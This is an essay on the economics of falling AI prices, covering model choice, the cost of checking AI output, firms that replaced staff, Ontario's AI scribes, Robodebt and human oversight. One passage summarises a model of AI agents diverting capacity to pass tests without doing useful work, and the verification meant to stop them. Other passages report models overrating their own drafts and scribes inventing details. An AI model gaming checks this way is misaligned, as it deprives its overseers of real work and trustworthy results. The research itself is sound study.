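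Vercel's customers send tens of trillions of tokens a month through its AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes July's drop in the average price per token entirely to customers' choice of models, since the average would hardly have moved if they had kept June's mix. Token use grew 59% that month, and roughly half of the added tokens ran on open models, mostly from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open models reached 56% of tokens in August and the average price fell another 23.2%.

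The typical customer's price changed much less than the average price. In July the median team on Vercel paid 2.9% less per token than in June. A quarter of teams cut their price by more than 30%, and most of those had been paying well above the average. Another quarter paid at least 20% more, mostly teams that had been using very cheap models. So some buyers were moving to cheaper models and others to more expensive ones.

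Some buyers have clearly switched to cheaper models. The startup Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Whether Lindy's customers now get more errors depends on how the two models compare on Lindy's tasks. A cheap model from 2026 may well be better than an expensive one from 2025, so buyers could be getting better work even after an 83% drop in the average price.

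Most of the spending on Vercel's platform in July went to expensive models. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of the tokens, while open models received under 9% for 36%. Vercel values all use at list prices, so customers with discounts paid less. Customers can switch models there by changing one line of code, so those who kept paying Anthropic's prices probably thought the extra quality was worth it.

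### How much more do buyers use when the price falls?

When AI gets cheaper, a firm that buys the same amount has money left over for checks or a better model. If it buys much more, the saving disappears. Economists measure how much use responds to price with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, total spending stays the same. Above one, total spending rises, which people in the industry call the Jevons paradox.

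Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model, so the companies' offerings differed only in price and service. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, which means a 10% price cut would bring a seller about 12% more use and 1% more revenue.

This figure overstates how much the whole market responds to price. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from other sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response isn't a decision by buyers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the short-run elasticity for the whole market is well below one. They don't rule out a larger effect over several years, since firms need time to find new uses for AI.

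A sale in the summer of 2026 was a more dramatic test. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy two new OpenAI models, the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. On 30 July, three weeks after launch, OpenAI also cut its own prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after launch. For most of the sale, Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less.

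OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of two discounted models, Terra and Luna, rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, a third model that launched on the same day but stayed at full price, rose by only 11%. At the discounted prices, daily spending would have more than doubled on Terra and risen by about 40% on Luna.

OpenRouter says that about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. But most of those companies, with Anthropic the main exception, sold more during the sale even as they lost share, so much of the extra use may have been new work. The figures also don't distinguish customers who gave up a better model for Luna from those who replaced a worse model with Terra.

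About a third of the customers who tried the models during the half-price sale were still using them in the six days after it ended. Total daily use was 38% higher in those six days than during the sale. The customers who stayed must have been much larger buyers than the ones who left. OpenAI's own price cuts still applied, so Luna cost 80% less than at launch.

### Do buyers pay more where mistakes cost more?

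A sensible buyer would use cheap models where errors do little harm and pay for accuracy where they do a lot. Vercel claims in its *AI Gateway production index* (2026) that its customers do this. It says back-office work, such as processing company records, needs stronger models because mistakes can cause legal or financial trouble, whereas people quickly correct a personal assistant's mistakes.

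In Vercel's figures for April, back-office work cost less per token than personal assistants. It used 15% of the tokens and accounted for 6% of the spending, while personal assistants used 40% of the tokens and accounted for 20% of the spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) ranks back-office work as the most expensive kind per token by June, with 5% of the tokens and 14% of the spending.

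In two months, the price of back-office tokens rose about sevenfold relative to the average. The harm from a wrong invoice can't have changed that much, so it seems more likely that a few large customers arrived or left. If so, the June figures are weak evidence too.

Prices on OpenRouter fit the theory even less well. In late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search engine optimisation (getting web pages to appear higher in search results). They paid $0.16 for legal work, slightly less than for translation. A bad legal answer can surely do more harm than a badly ranked web page. Some of those legal customers may have been summarising long documents that a lawyer would read anyway, so the price doesn't prove they were careless.

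A low price also doesn't always mean low quality. Nolan describes two companies that built legal tools on open Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted one to review documents, a job it had previously used Claude for. The legal software company Harvey trained another on legal tasks and says the model beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at complex ones. Harvey sells the product, so a buyer would want to test that claim, but a cheap model with the right training could well make fewer errors than an expensive general one.

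Many firms don't sort their work by risk. In the Azure records, just over half of the firms used a single model for everything in a given month. Most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work, so Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives. By contrast, teams that sent Vercel more than 10 million requests in April 2026 used 35 models on average, so they could at least have matched the model to the task.

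### When a cheap model costs more

In December 2026 Amazon released an open model called Ergo. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude. Which model is the better buy depends mainly on how easily the buyer can spot a failure.

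Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo costs 10 cents. If a failed program won't run, the buyer sees the failure at once and can try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a working program costs about 15 cents with Ergo ($0.10 ÷ 0.65) and $1.18 with Opus ($1 ÷ 0.85), so Ergo costs about an eighth as much.

Suppose failed programs look like working ones and nobody checks them. Out of 100 programs, the buyer ships 35 bad ones with Ergo and 15 with Opus. Ergo saves $90 but adds 20 bad programs, so the buyer breaks even if each extra bad program costs $4.50. A bug that takes a programmer ten minutes to fix will usually cost more than that.

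Paying someone to find the failures changes the comparison again:

| Cost of checking one attempt | Ergo, per working program | Opus, per working program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.15 | $1.18 |
| $1 | $1.69 | $2.35 |
| $5 | $7.85 | $7.06 |
| $10 | $15.54 | $12.94 |

*The checker finds every failure, and the buyer tries again until the program works.*

Opus is cheaper once a check costs more than about $2.83, because the checker's time spent on Ergo's extra failures then costs more than Ergo's low price saves. At $30 an hour, $2.83 pays for less than six minutes of checking.

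Repeated attempts may also help less than this suggests. A model that fails a task often fails it again in the same way, just as crowdworkers can all misread the same sarcastic comment. A buyer who can see failures could instead give every task to Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. For 100 tasks this would cost $45 instead of $100. It should also solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, since Opus would attempt every task Ergo fails. This saves money without lowering reliability, but only because the failures are easy to see.

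### Firms that replaced people

Buyers on OpenRouter and Vercel are mostly choosing between models. A firm that replaces an employee with AI takes a bigger risk, because it may also lose someone who noticed problems outside the job description.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff's union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and let the employees keep them. Callers ask for a person when an automated system can't help, so the bank could quickly see the failure in its own phone queues.

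In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and 25% fewer of them came back with the same problem. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

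Klarna kept its assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before. The company relied on the cheap service for most questions and spent some of the savings on bringing back people for the rest. The cooker firm might similarly keep its machine translation and pay a specialist to check the page about the valve.

According to news reports in June 2026, Ford had put about 350 engineers back on quality work after relying more on automation. A faulty part can pass through the factory unnoticed and fail years later, when thousands of cars may contain the same part. Because these mistakes are harder to see and cost more than a chat service's, a carmaker needs a much lower error rate to justify the same saving on staff. But Ford was already having trouble with recalls, and automation is only one possible cause, so the return of the engineers doesn't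 show how many faults the automated systems missed.

We can't tell from these cases how often replacing people goes wrong, because news reports leave out many of the successes and some of the failures. A company that apologises and rehires its staff makes the news, but one that automates its call centre without trouble rarely does. Nor does one whose service gets a little worse while its customers put up with it.

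### How good are the models at a whole job?

A test reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a better idea of what a firm would get from AI today. No model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%.

The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A manager who expected a finished report would have to redo much of the hardest work. These grades do not measure error rates, though, and a report that earns 82% may still save an employee hours.

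The same two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A buyer who relied on the index would have no reason to expect a 17-point gap on real work, and might choose the cheaper model.

The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. If a firm tries to save on human review by having a model check drafts it wrote, the model may therefore approve work that a person would send back.

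Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and some buyers need less. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. A firm that already uses contractors for such work could switch to AI without accepting worse results, but a firm that uses its own experts could not. A firm that could never afford either would get an analysis it didn't have before.

### Images and 3D models

Some buyers of creative work have refused the cheap option. Customers of CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used in games, animation and design, have tended to avoid models made with AI, which sellers can produce at very little cost.

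Buyers in a marketplace for digital images benefited from AI. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that sales and the quality of the images on offer both rose after the site began to allow AI-made images. Buyers had more images to choose from, while some artists who didn't use AI stopped selling there. The artists' losses did not come from buyers settling for worse images.

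Part of the difference may come from what customers can check before they pay. Someone buying a picture can reject one with a six-fingered hand, but someone buying a 3D model usually sees only a preview. The model can look perfect there even if its surface is built so badly that it can't be animated, which the buyer discovers after opening the file. A customer who has had to repair a few such models has good reason to pay more for one made by a person, or to avoid even good AI-generated models.

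## Can buyers see the errors, and who pays for them?

Someone who buys a badly built 3D model discovers the flaws when an animator opens the file. But many buyers of cheap work never discover its errors because they can't judge the work. Others could find the errors but have little reason to care, because the errors harm somebody else. The break-even calculation works only if the buyer knows the error rate and bears the whole loss. Otherwise, a buyer can calculate correctly and still accept too many errors.

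### How careless suppliers can drive out careful ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how hidden quality can ruin a market. In his example, used-car sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Ipeirotis used the same argument to explain why good workers earned so little on MTurk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that several agencies sell machine translations and all say a person has checked them. Careful agencies do check them, at a total cost of $9 a page. Careless ones skip the check and spend $1 a page. A checked page is worth $13 to the buyer and an unchecked page $3, but the buyer can't tell them apart.

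If one agency in five is careless, a page is worth $11 on average, so buyers will pay up to $11. A careful agency then earns $2 a page and a careless one earns $10. The higher profit attracts more careless agencies. Once half of all agencies are careless, the average page is worth only $8. Careful agencies then lose $1 on every page, so they leave the market or stop checking. Buyers end up with unchecked pages at $3 or less, although they would have paid a careful agency more than its costs.

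Cheaper AI makes it more profitable to pass off machine work as human work. Say an agency charges for human translation, which would cost it $30 a page, but secretly delivers machine translation. It saves $1 a page if the machine translation costs $29, and $29 a page if it costs $1. Falling AI prices can therefore lower reliability even when no buyer has agreed to accept more errors.

The market doesn't have to collapse. In this example, careful agencies survive as long as fewer than 40% of agencies are careless. Akerlof also noted that guarantees and brand names can help buyers tell good products from bad.

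### When the buyer never finds out

Someone who buys a bad used car usually finds out within weeks. Economists call a product whose quality becomes clear with use an experience good. The buyer of a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, may never find out how good it was. A driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. A hospital that gives patients instructions translated into Chinese may never connect a relapse with a mistranslated dose.

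A supplier of credence goods can cheat by doing too little, by selling more than the buyer needs, or by charging for work it never did. A translation agency might skim a text it promised to correct fully, sell an unnecessary second reading of a parking notice, or bill for a check that nobody made. The second reading only wastes money, but the other two leave errors in the text.

The same AI output can be easy for one buyer to judge and impossible for another. A lawyer can look up the cases cited in a memo, while a tenant facing eviction may have to take them on trust. Even an expert may miss some errors, since a program that runs as expected can still have a security hole.

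### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each: whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, people could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them, and they earned a bonus if the answer was right.

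People working alone get such questions right 50% to 60% of the time. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, or lemons, only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which exposed two thirds of the lemons. The rest did well on tests despite poor training data. A last group of 30 people, all facing nine lemons, also saw a label for data quality and could identify the one good system every time.

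The accuracy score helped people choose better systems. With three lemons in the pool, they got about 1.2 more answers right per ten, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine lemons, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

The score made no clear difference to how often people used AI. Across the groups with and without it, people delegated 60% of their decisions when three systems were lemons. When nine were lemons, they still delegated 33%, although a system picked at random would have been right less than a quarter of the time. Even people who could always find the good system used it for only 57.7% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have.

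People used AI too much when most of it was bad and too little when they knew it was good. This underuse counts against the idea that buyers always accept cheap automation. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgement, want to stay in control or distrust AI regardless of how it is labelled.

The experiment had no real sellers and its prices were fixed, so it could not test whether good suppliers leave. Participants also learned after each decision whether the answer was right, which a buyer of a credence good never learns. The lemons in the experiment were worse than a coin toss, and a cheap model that is wrong 5% of the time instead of 1% would be much harder to spot.

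### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Public purchasing records can show how much weight a buyer gives to accuracy. In 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from the audio of consultations. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had bidders confirm that they met certain requirements, then scored them out of 530 points. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the scores.

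| What Supply Ontario scored | Points available | Share of total | Average for approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Interface, training, pricing and other business matters | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A supplier needed 371 points to win approval and could have got there with no points at all for accuracy.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the bidders' notes. The notes from all 20 approved suppliers contained errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented details, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Bidders produced the notes in their own offices,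 so they could have run a recording several times and sent in the best result.

Ontario's own evaluators found the errors, but the agency gave them little weight. Ontario did not trade accuracy for a lower price, since pricing was only part of a category worth 5%.

Supply Ontario rejects the auditor's advice to increase that weight. It says its mandatory requirements and scoring together take enough account of accuracy, though it has agreed to set minimum scores in future. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objects that the test covered tools from 2024, and that every serious user expects a clinician to review the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also reports that the tools are changing quickly, but concludes that public bodies need to keep testing them. *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026), written by doctors who use scribes themselves,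 treats the agency's reliance on unchecked supplier claims as the most important finding.

The minister responsible also replied that people remain part of the process, according to CP24 (2026). A doctor who was in the room can spot a wrong drug by reading the note. Official guidance told doctors to check their notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario chose the tools, doctors had to catch the errors, and patients would suffer from any the doctors missed.

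### When someone else bears the loss

An *external cost* is the part of the loss that falls on someone other than the buyer. Suppose an AI document, like the cooker firm's page, costs $1 and has a 5% chance of containing an error. An $8 review prevents 0.04 errors per document, so it is worth its price if an error does more than $200 of harm.

Now suppose the buyer bears only a tenth of that harm. The buyer saves money by paying for review only if

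0.04 × (loss per error ÷ 10) > $8

which means only if the full loss per error is over $2,000.

| Full loss per error | Buyer's cost, no review | Buyer's cost, with review | Cost to everyone, no review | Cost to everyone, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 | $9.20 | $11 | $11 |
| $1,000 | $6 | $10 | $51 | $19 |
| $2,000 | $11 | $11 | $101 | $29 |
| $3,000 | $16 | $12 | $151 | $39 |

When an error causes a $2,000 loss, the buyer pays $11 per document with or without the review, but skipping it costs society $72 more per document. For any loss between $200 and $2,000, a well-informed buyer will skip the review even though it would save society more than it costs. A buyer who bears only a hundredth of the harm will skip it for any loss below $20,000.

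The AI's price doesn't affect these thresholds, but it does matter when the buyer is choosing between unchecked AI and a $30 translator who makes errors on 1% of pages. Cutting the AI's price from $10 to $1 raises the break-even loss from $500 to $725 for a buyer who bears every loss, and from $5,000 to $7,250 for one who bears only a tenth. On a page where an error does $6,000 of harm, the price cut leads the second buyer to switch to AI, which saves that buyer $29 and causes $240 of extra expected harm, nine-tenths of it to other people.

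### What a contract cannot specify

A buyer who cares about errors can write a contract that requires careful work, but some kinds of care are hard to define. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when this difficulty makes it risky for a government to hire a contractor instead of using its own staff. In their model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, but the cost cuts also damage quality. Nobody can describe either kind of change in a contract beforehand.

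A contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the saving. If effort *e* saves *c(e)* and does *b(e)* of damage to quality, the contractor keeps cutting until one more dollar of effort saves only a dollar, or *c′(e) = 1*. It should stop earlier, where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, because of the damage to quality. The contractor has to negotiate a higher price to be paid for improving quality, and it expects to get only half of the gain. It therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

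A public employee needs approval for either kind of change and gets even less of the gain, and so has little incentive to make one. Contracting out is therefore most attractive where improvements matter a lot, and least attractive where cost cuts do serious harm that the contract can't prevent. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's main example is private prisons, where the contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards and training them less.

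Translation contracts have the same weakness. A hospital can require a qualified translator to review and sign every sheet, but it can't easily specify how careful the review must be. Suppose the agency halves the time for each review, which saves it $4 a page but lowers the share of errors caught from 80% to 40%. Every sheet is still signed, but two more pages in every 100 go out with errors. If an error does $1,000 of harm, the extra errors cost patients an average of $20 a page, while the agency saves $4.

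### How Robodebt shifted the burden of checking

Keeping the work inside government doesn't always protect the people it affects. Australia's Department of Human Services itself devised the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme to save public money. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but it replaced careful human checks with cheap automatic decisions on a very large scale.

The department paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, and it looked for overpayments by comparing their reported earnings with tax records. Before 2015, a mismatch only prompted an officer to look into the case. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment, according to an overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme (reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023). They read each file and asked the recipient to explain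 the difference. If that didn't settle the matter, they asked the employer for detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data alone, without confirming it with anyone. Recipients now had to explain any mismatch themselves, mostly online, and if they didn't, the system raised a debt automatically. According to Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, the Royal Commission found that the aim was to reduce, and preferably remove, the department's human involvement.

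The tax records covered long periods, often a whole year, so the system spread the income evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a woman receives benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and calculates that she owes money.

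Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission points out that Australia had changed its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. An officer could have cleared up the mistake in minutes by phoning the woman in the example, whereas to correct it herself she might have to find payslips from a job she left five years ago.

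From July 2015 to November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongfully collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). Some recipients fell deep into debt, went without food or died by suicide.

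In the external-cost example, the buyer bore a tenth of the harm from an error. The department at first gained from its errors, because every false debt someone paid counted as money recovered. It therefore had a financial reason not to look for errors.

The government eventually bore the loss. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than all the unlawful debts it raised. But it was taxpayers who paid, years later, not the people who had claimed the savings.

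The low cost of automation was only one of the causes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was unlawful as well as inaccurate, so it would have been wrong even if officers had done it by hand. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show that the Commission also found dishonesty about the legal problems and public servants eager to please ministers who wanted savings. Automation made it affordable to apply a bad method to hundreds of thousands of people, and removing the officers' checks removed the easiest way to discover its faults.

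Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government has accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. One of them requires officials to document the assumptions and data behind their savings forecasts.

### Do firms always check too little?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a draft paper by a researcher at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that firms don't always check AI too little when some of the harm falls on others. It uses a mathematical model of an economy in which firms hand part of their production to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score for something the owner doesn't value, such as passing tests without writing working software. Computing capacity used to raise the score is lost to useful work. The model leaves out honest attempts that fail,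 so it covers only some of the errors that buyers worry about.

Market prices limit diversion. If agents divert more capacity, firms have a smaller supply of useful AI for their workers, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they return some capacity to useful work.

Diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, such as a failure spreading through shared computer systems. Each firm treats that risk as fixed, although its own agents add to it. The disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents, and prices do less to limit diversion. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy can settle with 3% or 87% of its AI capacity diverted, depending on how much diversion everyone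 expects.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn a score without doing the work. When every firm verifies more, useful output grows and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which reduces each owner's return and partly reverses the fall in diversion. Individual owners don't take this effect into account, so without a shared risk they would buy too much verification. With a shared risk, more verification also protects other firms, so owners may buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger.

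In the same model, people are better off if firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays roughly the same, while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. So the result doesn't mean firms can safely stop checking.

In the example of the $8 review, one firm's decision didn't affect wages, so more review was always better once an error cost over $200. Pinter's result matters when enough firms change how much they check to move wages. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and agents diverted less than 7% of capacity in all 12 central estimates, but that low figure came mostly from the models' own assumptions.

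### When do bad suppliers lose their customers?

A common reply to these worries is that careless suppliers don't last, because their customers warn others and switch to competitors. Dell, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna all changed course after cheaper customer service went badly, and no new law forced them to.

The threat of losing a customer deters a seller from skipping checks more strongly when the customer notices quickly. Suppose a translation agency sells one customer 100 pages a month at $11 a page and earns $2 on each after spending $8 on review. If it secretly skips the review, it makes an extra $800 a month. If the customer notices after a month and leaves, the agency loses the $200 a month it would have earned honestly, so it ends up worse off if the customer would have stayed for more than another four months. If the customer takes a year to notice, the agency has made an extra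 $9,600 and ends up worse off only if the customer would have stayed for more than another four years.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler also argued in 1981 that a supplier has a reason to keep its promises only if customers pay more than the work costs. If competition pushes the price down to $9.10, the honest agency earns only ten cents a page and loses little if the customer leaves. Price competition can therefore weaken the protection buyers expect from competition, unless they can also compare quality.

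Rare errors are hard to notice. A buyer who carefully checks 20 pages has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong even if 5% of pages contain an error. Large buyers can check more pages and keep records. In big anonymous markets, reputations are often too unreliable or too easy to manipulate to separate good suppliers from bad, according to research that Erlei and colleagues cite. MTurk's approval ratings had this problem.

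AI developers have more to lose than an anonymous worker. Buyers on OpenRouter mostly paid more for closed models than for open ones with the same benchmark score, and they may have been paying partly for a trusted name. A developer that earns such a premium has a strong reason to protect it. But developers replace their models often, so one model's good record is only a rough guide to the next. Pinter suggests that firms could also discipline developers by switching away from models that divert too much, but leaves that question to later research.

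Reputation protects outsiders only if harming them also hurts the buyer, for instance through lost sales, bad publicity or a lawsuit. The cooker firm will lose customers if newspapers report that someone was scalded after following its Polish manual. But people on benefits in Australia could not switch to another welfare agency. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income to raise debts for almost three more years.

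## Does human review survive when output is cheap?

Human review often continues, but it catches fewer errors than buyers expect. People check less carefully when a machine is usually right, and some firms give them too little time to check. Review works better when the reviewer already knows the right answer or a computer can test the work against fixed rules.

Checking becomes the main cost once production is nearly free. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, according to Lijo, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and GPT-5 took about four and a half. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review GPT-5's result, or 96% of the combined time.

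### Why more work goes unchecked

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which stays scarce. The range of work that AI can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. In this model, firms gain by using AI unchecked on tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, even if other people bear the harm.

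Cheaper AI can increase the amount of unchecked work even though, as shown earlier, its price doesn't affect whether a review is worth its cost. This is because a lower price brings in work that was never worth reviewing. Suppose the cooker firm gains 50 cents from having a customer comment translated, and a check costs $2. If AI translation costs $1 a comment, the firm translates nothing. If it costs one cent, the firm translates thousands of comments and checks none, as long as it expects errors to cost it less than 49 cents a comment. The firm then relies on far more unchecked text without having dismissed a reviewer.

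Catalini and colleagues also expect reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing the simpler parts of it for years, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience to review work. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior staff may add to the problem by writing down what they know, which gives developers the data to replace them.

Only part of this theory rests on observation. Researchers have measured the fall in AI prices. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the theory, though early models could do little else well. The link between verification and human time is an assumption, and it doesn't hold for every kind of work. The shortage of reviewers is a prediction that would take years to test. As one way to avoid it,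 Catalini and colleagues themselves suggest letting learners practise on simulated cases so they become experts sooner.

### Why two similar workers may check very differently

A firm may want every draft checked, but the worker who receives the draft decides how much effort to put into checking it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task personally, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker weighs the effort against their own loss from a failure, which may be much smaller than the employer's.

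In a simplified version with invented figures, a small difference in skill determines whether a worker checks the AI's output. The AI makes an error on 5% of pages, a check takes 8 minutes, and each error that gets out causes the worker 200 minutes of trouble. A worker who catches 82% of errors avoids an average of 8.2 minutes of trouble per page by checking, so checking is worthwhile. One who catches 78% would avoid only 7.8 minutes, so they stop checking. The first worker delivers errors on 0.9% of pages and the second on 5%.

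In the full model, workers can also check more lightly, which softens this jump, but they still either keep a task or hand it over completely. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. A worker who is bad at checking does a task personally if the effort required is just below a threshold and hands it over unchecked if it is just above, so the success rate drops from 75% to 65% at that point. Handing the task over leaves the worker better off and the employer worse off, even though nobody has misjudged the AI. Improving the AI can even reduce the quality of some workers' output, because they hand over more tasks.

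These results come from a mathematical model, but an AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment was similarly all-or-nothing. Lijo told it how often the drafts contained an error, what a check cost and what a missed error cost. In 96% of reviews, it checked either none of the nine figures or all of them. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% it checked every figure in every review. People may switch less abruptly between checking nothing and checking everything.

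### Knowing which parts to check

Review costs less if the reviewer can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* tested this on six kinds of document work in finance, using 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. In 57 of them, the AI got everything right in a single demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard for regular use, which required at least 99% accuracy over repeated runs, consistent answers, genuine quotations from the source and confidence ratings that separated right answers from wrong ones.

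The plain version of the tools got 96.2% of items right but gave no confidence ratings, so a reviewer had to check everything. A version that cited its sources and rated its confidence was slightly less accurate, at 94.8%. But in 17 of 20 cases, a reviewer could keep the remaining errors to 1% by checking only 49% of its output.

Accuracy still played a part in 22 of the 25 cases where a tool passed the demonstration but failed the stricter standard. Confidence ratings also don't work everywhere. When the tools summarised real company filings, their ratings were hardly better than chance at identifying the wrong statements.

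### Do people pay less attention to better AI?

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people to check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested it with 181 professional recruiters, who were hired to pick out candidates who were good at mathematics. Each recruiter read 44 applications. Dell'Acqua had built these from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so the candidates' true ability was known. Some recruiters got advice from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, some from one they knew was right 75% of the time, and some got no advice.

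Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

The difference in accuracy was small. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters chose correctly 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. The two AI groups differed significantly only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

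He also points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed the better AI. They did worse because they overruled good advice. A reviewer helps only if she can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, and these recruiters mostly couldn't.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data. In one of its studies, labellers missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

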